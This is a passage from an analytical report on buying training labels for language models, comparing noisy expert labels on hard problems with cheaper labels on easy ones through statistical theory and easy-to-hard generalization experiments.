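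In one of the two errors, the answer key swapped the first two answers to a question that asked students to identify three ways of drawing a sample. Errors on easy problems are likely to be slips like this, which have little to do with the content, whereas an expert can get a hard problem wrong because of a misunderstanding. If so, easy labels have an advantage beyond their lower error rate, because slips give a student model less of a pattern to learn.

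Easy questions can still be badly written. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exams. In this check, every question in HellaSwag, a set of model-generated common-sense questions, broke at least two rules. Crowdsourced and automatically generated questions were generally worse than those from student exams. The most common flaws were unclear wording and poorly chosen wrong options, so most of the flaws don't make the answer key wrong. GPT-5 was also an imperfect judge, agreeing with human annotators 81% of the time, when calling everything flawless would have matched them 74% of the time.

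Balepur and colleagues also looked at MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU made by other researchers. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions from student exams, and MMLU-Pro added options written by a language model that were meant to be wrong. Some of them were also right, so part of the added difficulty for models came from flawed questions.

Labels on easy problems can therefore be wrong too, but they are cheap to clean. If two people each get 5% of a set of arithmetic problems wrong, independently, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. Having every problem answered twice and keeping those on which the answers match costs the developer between $4 and $7 per problem at the tutoring rates quoted earlier, compared with $25 for one unchecked specialist answer to a GPQA question.

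### From benchmarks to training labels

The error rates in these audits don't carry over directly to training data. They are too high in one respect, because many of the questions passed a filter that favours wrong answer keys. A developer who commissions labels on ordinary graduate-level problems doesn't have to use such a filter.

In another respect, these error rates are too low. Each question in FrontierMath and GPQA received more expert attention than a company is likely to pay for when it orders 20,000 labels. Many contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were working for the chance of a prize or co-authorship, and knew that other researchers would see their answers. Someone paid by the hour to write answers for a private dataset has less reason to spend extra time on a difficult problem.

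Auditors also count faults by how much they harm a test, which can differ from how much they harm training. An ambiguous question can unfairly lower a model's score but may do little harm as training material if the answer fits the more natural reading. An invalid written solution doesn't affect a test that scores only final answers, but a model trained on that solution learns to reproduce it.

The errors that audits miss may be more worrying for training than the ones they catch. Several of the audits used models to find suspicious answers, which works well when the model is right and the expert is wrong, but misses mistakes that both make. A student model could also pick up these shared mistakes most easily. An audit can therefore remove most of the random errors and leave a smaller set of more systematic ones.

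Whether reviewers could judge an answer also depended on the subject. Among the flagged questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they could usually decide whether a mathematics answer was right, and often found it wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they marked the large majority of the answers they didn't approve as uncertain. Paying for more checks would help the developer much more in mathematics than in engineering or the humanities.

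A developer can get a more relevant figure by asking a second specialist to answer a random sample of the purchased questions without seeing the first answers. At $25 each, 100 answers would cost $2,500, a quarter of the $10,000 budget. If the two specialists disagreed on 20 of the 100, the disagreement rate for the whole set would probably be between 13% and 29%. If they were equally reliable, made mistakes independently and never gave the same wrong answer, the error rate of the purchased labels would be about 11%, slightly more than half the disagreement rate.

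## What statistical theory says about accuracy, price and difficulty

A developer who knows that 11% or 30% of the hard labels are wrong still has to work out how much less to pay for them. Statistical theory gives an answer for the simplest case, in which every label is a yes or a no and the errors are random. We calculated the break-even figures below from that case, so they are rough guides, not measurements of how language models learn.

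### How much a noisy label is worth

If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, a labeller who gets each answer wrong with probability e gives an average label of (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e when the true answer is yes. With 30% noise, the average falls from 1 to 0.4, so the signal shrinks by more than half.

Suppose that the answer is yes for 55% of the questions that mention a certain enzyme, and the student has to pick up this slight tendency. The average clean label on those questions is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. With 30% noise, only 52% of the labels are yes, and the average falls to 0.04. The random error in an average of n such labels is about 1/√n in both cases. For the average to reach twice its random error, the student needs 400 clean labels or 2,500 noisy ones. A noisy label is therefore worth 0.16 of a clean one, and in general:

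value of a noisy label = (1 − 2e)²

The value is 0.81 at 5% noise, 0.64 at 10%, 0.36 at 20%, and zero at 50%, where the labels are coin flips.

The squared rule discounts noisy labels more heavily than a count of correct answers does. In the $10,000 example, 140 of the 200 hard labels were correct, at a cost of about $71 per correct label. Under the squared rule, the 200 labels are worth only 32 clean ones, at $312.50 each. The 60 wrong labels cancel 60 correct ones, and the student has to detect the remaining surplus of 80 against the random variation of all 200.

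The same factor appears in a theorem about a real learning method. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier answers a new question by a majority vote among the k most similar labelled ones. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) split its excess error (its error above the best attainable rate) into a variance part and a bias part. They proved that random noise multiplies the leading variance term by 1/(1 − 2e)² and leaves the leading bias term unchanged. Rearranging their formula shows that n noisy labels give the same excess error as (1 − 2e)²n clean ones, if k is adjusted to suit. The result holds for large datasets under some technical conditions, and language models learn very differently from nearest-neighbour classifiers.

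The rule overstates the value of noisy labels when the pattern is strong. Suppose the student is choosing between two opposite rules, one of which always gives the right answer. One clean label is enough to identify it. With 30% noise, the student needs 15 labels for the majority to favour the right rule 95% of the time, so each is worth about a fifteenth of a clean one instead of a sixth. Mathematics problems with definite answers may be closer to this case than to the enzyme example.

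The rule undervalues noisy labels when there are more than two possible answers and the errors are scattered among the wrong ones. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the signal shrinks to 1 − 4e/3. At 30% noise, the label's value, which is the square of the signal, is 0.36 instead of 0.16. For open-ended answers, the value approaches (1 − e)², or 0.49. But experts' mistakes probably aren't so evenly spread, since a good multiple-choice question has at least one tempting wrong option.

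### When easy labels are the better purchase

Let t be the value of a clean easy label as a fraction of a clean hard one, when the aim is to do well on hard problems. If t is 0.1, ten clean easy labels improve the student as much as one clean hard label. Easy labels are the better purchase if

t × (1 − 2e_easy)² / c_easy > (1 − 2e_hard)² / c_hard

With 5% noise on the easy labels, 30% on the hard ones, and hard labels twice as expensive, the break-even value of t is (0.16 / 2) / 0.81, or about 0.10. If the hard labels have only 10% noise, the break-even value rises to about 0.40. The table gives the break-even transfer at other prices, with the noise on easy labels held at 5%.

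| Noise on hard labels | Hard label costs 2 times as much | 10 times | 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.032 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

Price matters at least as much as accuracy here. Cutting the noise on hard labels from 30% to 10% makes each one four times as valuable, but most documented prices for graduate-level answers are well over four times those for school-level answers. At $2 per easy label and $50 per hard label, the developer's $10,000 buys the equivalent of 4,050 clean easy labels or 32 clean hard ones. The easy labels would be the better purchase even if one clean hard label were worth 100 clean easy ones.

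The factor t compares individual labels, while the Supervision Gap Recovered compares the scores of trained models. A student could recover 90% of the gap but need ten times as many easy labels to do it, and the 90% figure alone wouldn't show this.

Under this rule, each label adds a fixed amount, so spending the whole budget on whichever kind adds more per dollar is always at least as good as buying a mixture. A mixture can be better only if at least one kind of label has diminishing returns, or if the two kinds provide different information.

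### Paying for more than one answer

The developer could have several people answer each problem and take the majority answer, instead of buying more problems. With three independent answers at 30% noise, the majority is wrong if at least two are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. This about doubles the value of the label, from 0.16 to 0.32, for three times the labelling cost.

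If problems are free, it is therefore better to label three times as many problems once each than to label each problem three times. If problems cost money, labeling each one three times becomes worthwhile when obtaining a problem costs about as much as one label (0.97 times as much). At 10% noise, a problem would have to cost about four times as much as a label, because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

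GPQA's prices are close to the first of these break-even points. Writing a question and its answer costs about $50, and each further specialist's answer costs about $25. If the writer's answer counts as one of the three votes, a question costs about $50 with one label and $100 with three, so the two policies are almost equally good at 30% noise. For questions that already exist, one answer each would be better.

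The developer can save money by asking for a third answer only when the first two disagree. At 30% noise, this happens 42% of the time, so the average falls to 2.42 answers per problem, while the final error rate stays at 21.6%. Repeated answers are then worth buying once a problem costs about 0.4 times as much as an answer, but still not when problems are free.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, did a similar calculation for test sets, asking how to spend a fixed number of noisy labels to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. Collecting three votes per question raises the signal by a factor of at most 1.5, whereas using three times as many questions raises it by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. They proved that one label per question is best when the budget is large enough, and found no exception in a numerical search of more than four billion smaller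 cases. The result can fail if unlabelled questions are expensive or if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier.

Results from training experiments are more mixed. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, randomly flipped labels in 12 datasets with yes-or-no labels and trained decision trees, which classify an example through a sequence of simple tests. In one comparison, an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, and labellers were right only 60% of the time. Five labels per example beat one on 11 datasets and at least tied on the other. The squared rule predicts this too, since five votes at that accuracy are worth 3.3 times as much as one and cost twice as much, including the example.

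But Sheng and colleagues also found an exception to the rule, in which relabelling worked better even though new examples were free. On a dataset of mushrooms, with labellers who were right 60% of the time, relabelling the same 100 examples improved accuracy more than labelling new ones. When labellers were right 80% of the time and there were 50 examples to start from, labelling new ones worked better. The exception may be due to the strong pattern in the data, since a decision tree can classify the mushrooms perfectly after some training on clean labels. In such a case, clean labels improve accuracy more than the rule implies, which makes relabelling more useful.

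Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) recommend the opposite in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. Their method trains a model on the noisy labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and then retrains with more weight on the likelier answers. For yes-or-no questions, equally reliable workers and a large enough budget, they derived that one label per example is best if the workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, so repeated labels aren't necessarily better below it. One label per image still gave the lowest error in one of their image experiments, where only a fifth of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest guessed among ten categories. With an older method that estimates reliability only from agreement between workers, accuracy improved as the number of labels per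 image rose from one to five.

These results are compatible. Khetan and colleagues assume that examples cost almost nothing and that the model can identify the careless workers, while Sheng and colleagues mostly study expensive examples and don't try to estimate who is reliable. A developer with a few dozen specialists who each answer hundreds of existing questions is closer to the situation Khetan and colleagues describe. However, a student model that is bad at graduate-level chemistry won't help much to identify careless chemists.

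Choosing which labels to recheck matters more than choosing how often to recheck all of them. In another experiment with labellers who were right 60% of the time, Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling every example in turn with relabelling those whose correct label was uncertain according to both the existing votes and a set of trained models. Average accuracy across the datasets was 73.7% with the first method and 79.5% with the second.

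This kind of targeting is harder on hard problems. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) points out that a hard example with a correct label resembles a mislabelled one during training. The model learns both late and with low confidence, so a filter that removes suspicious labels also throws away many of the hard examples. Forouzesh and Thiran had more success on image data by measuring, halfway through training, how far an example lies from the average of its labelled class. For the developer, sending suspicious answers to a second specialist is safer than deleting them, but part of the money will go on confirming correct labels on hard problems.

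### Errors that more labels cannot average out

Everything so far assumes random errors. Suppose instead that 30% of the questions require a formula that every specialist has learned wrongly, and that the labels on all the other questions are right. The outcome error rate is still 30%, but a student that learns perfectly from these labels will reach only 70% accuracy. Buying more labels won't raise that, and neither will asking three specialists each question, because all three will make the same mistake.

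Cannings and colleagues show that the noise rate can vary from question to question without changing which classifier is best, as long as on each question it is below 50% and doesn't depend on the true answer. Given enough data, a learner such as nearest neighbours will then still approach the best attainable accuracy. Specialists' extra mistakes on harder questions therefore do no permanent harm, unless the labels on some questions are wrong more often than right.

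How much this matters depends on how good the student already is. If 10% of the hard labels contain a shared mistake, a student that scores 50% on hard questions can improve a lot by learning from those labels, but one that scores 88% has almost nothing to gain and may pick up the mistake.

Random errors can also do harm that more data doesn't repair, if the learning method relies on a quantity they distort. Cannings and colleagues simulated a task in which 10% of the true labels are yes, then flipped 30% of all labels at random. This raises the share of yes labels to 34%, because there are many more no labels to flip. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates two groups with a straight line, uses that share to decide where to put the line. Its error rate stayed above the best attainable 7.0% even with large amounts of data, while nearest neighbours and another common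 method were much less affected. The same distortion could arise for a developer whose labels are mostly of one kind, such as judgements that a solution is correct.

The distribution of errors matters even when they are not universal. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) made noisy labels by training a range of image classifiers on part of a dataset and having them label the rest. These simulated labellers make most of their mistakes on ambiguous pictures, as people do. On two-way tasks such as telling cats from dogs, most training methods did worse with these labels than with the same number of random errors. Gu and colleagues think this is because the mistakes cluster around the boundary that the student has to learn. With 100 categories, the simulated labels usually did less damage than random errors, since a labeller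 who gets a mammal wrong will usually choose another mammal.

By analogy, a specialist's near miss on an open-ended chemistry question may do less damage than an arbitrary wrong answer, while a wrong yes-or-no answer on a borderline question may do more. A single error rate doesn't distinguish between these errors.

### Why easier tasks can lose more to noise

Gu and colleagues also tested whether label noise reduces accuracy more on easy tasks or on hard ones. They measured difficulty by the accuracy a model reached with clean labels. Their easier two-way task was telling cats from dogs (97.8%), and the harder one was classifying scans of lymph node tissue (87.7%). They also built three 20-way tasks from a larger set of images, with clean accuracies of 79.9%, 65.2% and 55.4%. They then trained models on each task with different amounts of label noise. As noise increased, accuracy in percentage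 points fell faster on the easier tasks, in both the two-way and 20-way comparisons.

They explain that the categories in a hard task already overlap, so mislabelling some examples changes the overall pattern very little. In an easy task, the categories are well separated, so a mislabelled example lands in the middle of a group where it clearly doesn't belong. The choice between two opposite rules also suggests that noise removes more information when a clean label would nearly settle which rule is right.

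Part of the difference may come from how the damage was measured. A model that scores 97.8% on a two-way task can lose almost 48 points before it falls to the 50% expected from guessing, while one that scores 87.7% can lose fewer than 38. The two-way tasks also used different networks, although the 20-way tasks did not.

The finding counts less against easy labels than it first seems to, because it concerns tasks with similar amounts of noise, and easy labels usually have much less. It also concerns accuracy on the task the labels came from, whereas the developer will test the student on harder problems. It does strengthen the case for cleaning easy labels. By the squared rule, having two people answer every arithmetic problem is a poor use of the budget, since it roughly doubles the price but raises the value of a label only from 0.81 to 0.99. If noise is more damaging on easy problems than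 the rule assumes, the second answer could be worth paying for.

### When extra easy labels stop helping

The break-even table is calculated as if the 5,000th easy label were as useful as the first. But a student can learn only a limited amount about quantum chemistry from school-level science, and once it has learned that, more easy labels add nothing. Hard labels may improve the student more slowly per dollar, but they can eventually improve it more.

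Suppose easy labels can raise accuracy on hard questions by at most 14 points and hard labels by at most 20. Suppose also that the student gets half of either maximum gain from the equivalent of 100 clean hard labels, and that t is 0.1. With the earlier prices of $2 and $50 and noise rates of 5% and 30%, the gains would be as follows.

| Budget | Gain from easy labels only | Gain from hard labels only |
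|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 11.2 points | 4.8 points |
| $65,000 | 13.5 points | 13.5 points |
| $100,000 | 13.7 points | 15.2 points |
| $1,000,000 | 14.0 points | 19.4 points |

We invented the ceilings and the learning speed, so the $65,000 figure is only illustrative, but any ceiling on transfer produces a crossover at some budget, as long as hard labels have a higher ceiling than easy ones. Just below the crossover, a developer who has bought only easy labels gains almost nothing from the last few thousand dollars and would probably do better to spend them on hard labels. Mallen and Belrose found a comparable pattern when they varied the care taken in labelling instead of the difficulty, and careful labels did better at large budgets. Systematic errors favour easy labels, because they lower the ceiling for hard ones.

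### Traces and students that need few labels

The squared rule treats a label as a single yes or no, so it fits traces badly. Suppose 30% of five-step traces contain one wrong step, which makes the final answer wrong. The rule gives a value of 0.16 when applied to the final answers, but 0.77 when applied to the steps as separate labels, because only 6% of the steps are wrong.

Neither figure is reliable. Steps depend on one another, and the wrong step may be the only one the student didn't already know how to do. Traces with correct answers can also contain bad reasoning, as many of the written solutions in Humanity's Last Exam did. But the rule clearly doesn't justify dismissing a set of traces just because half of the final answers are wrong. It also doesn't carry over directly to RLVR, where a wrong answer key affects only the reward.

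Pretraining also weakens the rule. Gu and colleagues found that image models pretrained on a large general collection lost less accuracy to noisy labels on cats and dogs, and on a ten-way task, than models trained from scratch. Pretraining gave no protection on the lymph node scans, which look nothing like the pictures in that collection. Similarly, a language model pretrained on a lot of chemistry text may lose less accuracy to wrong chemistry labels than to wrong labels in a field that its pretraining text hardly covered.

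The rule also ignores how few labels elicitation may need. Even if 50 good labels are enough, it gives 5,000 labels a hundred times the value of 50. At GPQA's prices, 50 new graduate-level questions with two specialist checks each would cost about $5,000, half of the developer's budget, and their error rate would be far below the 30% assumed in the break-even calculation.

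## Experiments on exam questions with easy and hard labels

The break-even table depends on t, the value of a clean easy label as a fraction of a clean hard one, which can't be derived from theory. Hase and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly, using exam questions that people had already graded by difficulty. Their main student model was Llama-2-70b, which Meta released in 2023. They used the base version, which is pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

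The questions came from four collections: ARC, MMLU, StrategyQA and GSM8K. ARC covers American school science from third to eighth grade. The researchers took 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions from MMLU in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. For each collection, the researchers trained the student on easy or hard questions and tested it on hard ones.

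### How much of the gain easy labels recover

They scored the result with a ratio:

Supervision Gap Recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, measured after training on easy labels, after training on hard labels, and with no labels. Suppose the student gets 40% of the college questions right without training, 50% after training on college labels, and 49% after training on the same number of high-school labels. The easy labels have then recovered 9 of the 10 points gained with hard labels, or 90%. If the easy labels had worked better than the hard ones, the ratio would be above 100%.

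Burns and colleagues used the performance gap recovered, a metric whose baseline is the weak teacher's score instead of the untrained student's. Hase explained the switch to the student's score in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). Pretrained models sometimes do better than laypeople without any further training, so a lay teacher's score would be too low a baseline.

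In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten labelled examples into the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Collection | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
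| ARC, by expert rating | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC, by cognitive skill | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

Hase and colleagues summarise these results as 70–100% and call them statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The StrategyQA result is consistent with anything from easy labels being useless to their being better than hard ones.

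The margins are wide partly because the ratio has a small denominator. Across all the MMLU questions, ten examples raised accuracy by 8.5 points, from 48.3% to 56.8%. If the gap on college questions is about the same, a two-point error in the score after easy training would move the ratio by 24 percentage points. When Hase and colleagues used larger samples with questions of every difficulty, all six estimates were between 87% and 100%. The general finding is therefore more secure than the individual figures for hard questions.

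The two lowest figures come from StrategyQA and GSM8K, where the examples included written reasoning as well as answers. In the interview, Hase says the gap seems to grow when a model trained on short, simple reasoning problems is tested on long ones. This may mean that training on easy problems transfers less well when the examples include written reasoning, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error for both datasets are so large.

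Model size made little difference. On MMLU, the ratio was close to 100% for versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

A bigger jump in difficulty did reduce transfer. Hase and colleagues gave Llama-2-70b ARC examples and tested it on the college questions from MMLU. The Supervision Gap Recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. The drop from 97% with high-school examples to 74% may be due as much to subject as to difficulty, because ARC doesn't cover mathematics or computer science, but the further drop to 57% is harder to attribute to subject.

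These differences are small when measured in accuracy. If the full gap is 8.5 points, the student scores about 1.5 points lower with third-grade examples than with eighth-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also tested Mixtral-8x7B, which scored between 52.8% and 55.3% on the college questions whether its ten examples came from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college.

### The price and noise tests

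In the budget test, hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, and Hase and colleagues compared training sets of equal cost, such as 40 easy labels versus 20 hard ones. The sets ranged from 10 to 320 labels. They trained a linear probe, which takes the numbers inside the language model after the model has read a question and one of the answer options (16,384 numbers for Llama-2-70b), multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. The option with the highest total is the probe's answer. Training changes only these weights, not the language model.

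Easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions "more often than not". This is to be expected if an easy label is about as useful as a hard one, since the easy set is always twice as big.

For the noise test, they used the MMLU questions and the same kind of probe, with equal numbers of easy and hard labels. They mislabelled p% of the easy examples and 2p% of the hard ones. Easy labels were the better choice once p reached about 10%, when 20% of the hard labels were wrong. They don't describe how they chose the wrong answers. If they used the simplest method, picking one of the other three options at random, the experiment tested only random errors.

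If the errors were random, the crossover gives a rough value for t. By the squared rule for four options, a label with 10% noise is worth 0.75 of a clean one, and a label with 20% noise is worth 0.54. For the two purchases to break even, a clean high-school label must be worth 0.54 / 0.75 of a clean college label, so t is about 0.7. At half the price, easy labels would then be worth 1.4 times as much per dollar without noise, which agrees with the budget test. With 10% noise in the easy labels and 20% in the hard ones, the easy labels would be worth twice as much per dollar. Hase and colleagues didn't test that combination because they never varied price and noise together.

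Both assumed ratios are open to question. To support the price ratio, Hase and colleagues point out that their MMLU subset has almost twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but the number of questions in a collection is weak evidence of what each one cost. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a blog post for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) claims only that some kinds of hard data can easily cost twice as much and be twice as noisy. The documented prices for school-level and graduate-level answers differ by a factor of at least seven.

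For the noise ratio, they cite estimates that experts get 89.8% of MMLU right and at most 72% of GPQA. Those error rates are about 10% and at least 28%, so the ratio is closer to one to three. The audits suggest that school-level answer keys probably also have less than 10% noise. At 5% noise on easy labels and 30% on hard ones, and with t at 0.7, an easy label is worth about 0.6 of a clean hard label and a hard one only 0.36, so easy labels are the better choice even at the same price. Careful checking by specialists can reverse this order. If it reduces the noise on hard labels to 9%, and easy labels have 2%, a hard label is worth 0.77 and an easy one 0.66, and the choice depends on price again.

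The noise test also used answer keys only. *Guiding Through Complexity* reports the opposite result for worked solutions in mathematics.

### What a few examples can have taught

Hase and colleagues used small training sets, with at most 160 labels outside the budget test, because they had only 603 college questions and needed most of them for testing. The developer's 5,000 easy labels would be about 16 times the size of the largest training set in the budget test.

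It isn't clear that the extra labels would have helped. Hase and colleagues also report the accuracy of Llama-2-70b after each kind of training on randomly chosen questions of all difficulties. "Fine-tuning" here means QLoRA, an efficient method that trains a small set of added parameters.

| Collection | No labels | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on 160 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% |
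| MMLU | 48.3% | 56.8% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% | 52.6% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% | 75.1% |

In three of the four collections, putting ten or fewer examples in the prompt helped more than fine-tuning on 160. On GSM8K, eight worked problems raised the model's score from 5% to 56%. A model can't learn that much arithmetic from eight problems, so it must have been able to do most of it already, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to write.

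Fine-tuning on 160 labels took about a dozen updates, which gave the model little chance to learn college chemistry. A linear probe can't teach the model any chemistry, because it only reads the model's existing representations. The budget and noise tests used only probes, so they compare how well easy and hard labels elicit what the model already knows. They don't show which labels would be better for teaching it something new.

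To find out what the examples were eliciting, Hase and colleagues replaced the exam questions in the prompt with trivial ones, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. If the model only needed to see the format of a multiple-choice test, these should have worked as well as the exam questions. They helped, but not as much. Hase estimates in the interview that they account for about half of the effect of easy labels, though he calls the figure noisy. He suggests that the trivial questions prompt the model to be truthful, and that school-level biology questions also prompt it to use what it knows about biology.

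About half of the benefit would then come from labels that cost almost nothing, and the rest may not cost much either. If ten examples are enough, the developer could commission ten graduate-level questions with two specialist checks each for about $1,000, or take ten school-level questions from an existing collection for free. The developer should expect similar results from both. Paying for the graduate-level questions matters only if the student can keep improving well beyond ten examples, and these experiments stop too early to show whether it can.

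Contamination could produce the same pattern. Hase and colleagues couldn't verify that the test questions were absent from the pretraining text. If a student had memorised the answers to college questions, training might only need to elicit them, and easy examples would do that as well as hard ones. Llama 2 is also far behind current models. A stronger model has probably learned more college chemistry, which favours elicitation but also leaves fewer college questions on which any label could help.

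Hase limits the encouraging results to tasks that a capable model probably already knows how to do and only needs steering toward. He contrasts these with novel tasks, where there is no reason to think pretraining supplied the skill. In older experiments, neural networks often failed when they had to combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways.

### Sorting questions by what models find hard

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer. It measured difficulty using language models' results on a public leaderboard instead of human opinions. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each of its six question sets, which included ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the hardest level of the competition dataset MATH.

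To turn these results into difficulty scores, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty β, and chooses them to fit the record of right and wrong answers as well as possible under the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% if its ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if it is two units lower. Refitting the scores with a random quarter of the models left the order of the questions almost unchanged.

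Kordi and colleagues then divided each collection into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest on groups next to the one used for training and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly on the harder half. Across collections, a large enough difference could make a model perform worse than before training.

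Training on hard labels had the same limitation. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks chosen because language models struggled with them, training on the hardest questions reduced accuracy on easy ones. Results also varied by dataset and model. Training on ARC produced almost no gains at any distance, while on GSM8K the Qwen models transferred moderately well and the Llama models mostly didn't.

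Wrong answer keys could have been concentrated among the questions that models failed, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Kordi and colleagues checked samples by hand and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K's hardest tenth, they found five wrong keys, or under 4% of the group. That is too few to explain the results, and it suggests that GSM8K as a whole has very few wrong keys, because they should be concentrated in that group.

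They also tried GPQA's extended set, but left it out of their main results. Each tenth contained fewer than 55 questions, and the students showed no meaningful sign of learning from them. Spending half the budget on 50 well-checked graduate-level questions could therefore fail in the same way, although a larger student or a different training method might do better with 50 labels.

### Why the two studies disagree

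Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how difficulty is measured. Human measures of difficulty corresponded poorly to difficulty for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length in MATH, but the same correlation was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forwards was in the hardest tenth of ARC for models, while a postgraduate question about depositing thin films was in the easiest tenth of GPQA's extended set. A training set of questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for the student model, so apparent transfer from easy to hard questions may partly come from training on questions as hard as the test questions.

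This explanation does little to weaken a developer's case for buying easy labels. Labels cost more for questions that people find harder, so the best use of the budget depends on how well training transfers between levels of human difficulty. The best questions to label would be ones that people find easy and the student finds hard, and Kordi and colleagues' examples suggest that some exist.

But the measure can't explain everything, because Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how badly a group of smaller models did on them and still found high recovery. They compared the easiest 30% with the hardest 30%, whereas Kordi and colleagues could compare across a wider gap, the easiest 10% with the hardest 10%.

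The scores also measure different things. Kordi and colleagues report the change in accuracy from the untrained model, while the Supervision Gap Recovered divides that change by the gain from hard labels. If hard labels add one point and easy labels add 0.9, transfer is negligible by the first measure and 90% by the second. There were hardly any gains on ARC, so it provides little evidence about which labels are better.

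Another likely reason is the choice of student model. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions and answer questions, so a few easy examples had less ability left to elicit. The base version of Llama-2-70b had more to gain from being shown the task. If this is right, the near-perfect recovery in the earlier study applies mainly to the first few labels a model gets, and a developer who starts from a chat model should expect results more like those of Kordi and colleagues.

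They also trained more heavily, making five passes through the data and updating all of the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on MATH's own answers or its correct, human-written solutions made every model significantly worse at mathematics, which is discouraging for anyone about to pay experts for traces. They had to replace the solutions with correct ones written by a Qwen or Llama model. Some of the losses on other collections may also come from the style of the labels rather than their difficulty.

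Neither study settles the budget question for large numbers of labels. Kordi and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels, without added noise or different prices, and most of their groups had only about a hundred questions.

### Mixing difficulties

Both studies trained on easy or hard questions separately, so they don't show whether a mixture would be better. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) tested mixtures in machine translation, where the aim was to translate technical terms correctly. The total number of examples stayed the same, and all of them passed the same quality checks. Accuracy on the terms rose from 78.7% with only easy examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. But a mixture with 25% hard examples achieved 71% of that gain, and for English to German, 75% hard examples did slightly better than 100%.

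If expert labels behaved like this, a mixture would be good value. The set with a quarter hard examples gives 71% of the improvement. It costs 63% as much as the all-hard set if hard labels are twice the price of easy ones, and 29% as much if they are 17 times the price. However, translating terms is very different from answering chemistry questions, and the hard examples in this experiment were no noisier than the easy ones.

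*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) provides some support from mathematics. Its student models learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies the training signal. Students trained only on GSM8K, or only on problems rated above 8 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 9, generally did worse than students trained on a collection with a wide range of difficulties. The collections differed in more than difficulty, so variety of subject or wording may account for part of the advantage.

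## Experiments on mathematics with correct easy and wrong hard solutions

Most labels in the exam experiments were answer keys. A wrong key has no correct part, but a wrong worked solution may contain a dozen sound steps and one slip. *Guiding Through Complexity*, by Xuan He, Da Yin and Nanyun Peng, compares worked solutions to easy and hard mathematics problems as training data. Solutions to hard problems were better even when nine out of ten ended in a wrong answer, which is close to the opposite of what Hase and colleagues found with noisy keys.

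### Building the two training sets

He, Yin and Peng drew 42,274 hard problems with correct worked solutions from existing collections. Just over half were exercises from Chinese schools, and most of the rest were synthetic problems modelled on American competitions. So "hard" here means roughly the last years of school plus some competition mathematics, not graduate-level work.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made the easy set by splitting each hard problem into two or three subtasks. It was given the full solution and derived each subtask's solution from it. In one hard problem, a student has to find formulas for two sequences and then the sum of a third sequence built from both. The student first has to work out the common difference of one sequence from a condition on three of its terms. The corresponding subtask gives the common difference, 2, and the student has to find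 only the formula.

GPT-4o-mini also removed subtasks that lacked necessary information, took fewer than three steps, or nearly repeated the original problem. Solutions to the remaining subtasks averaged about six steps, compared with 13 for the full problems.

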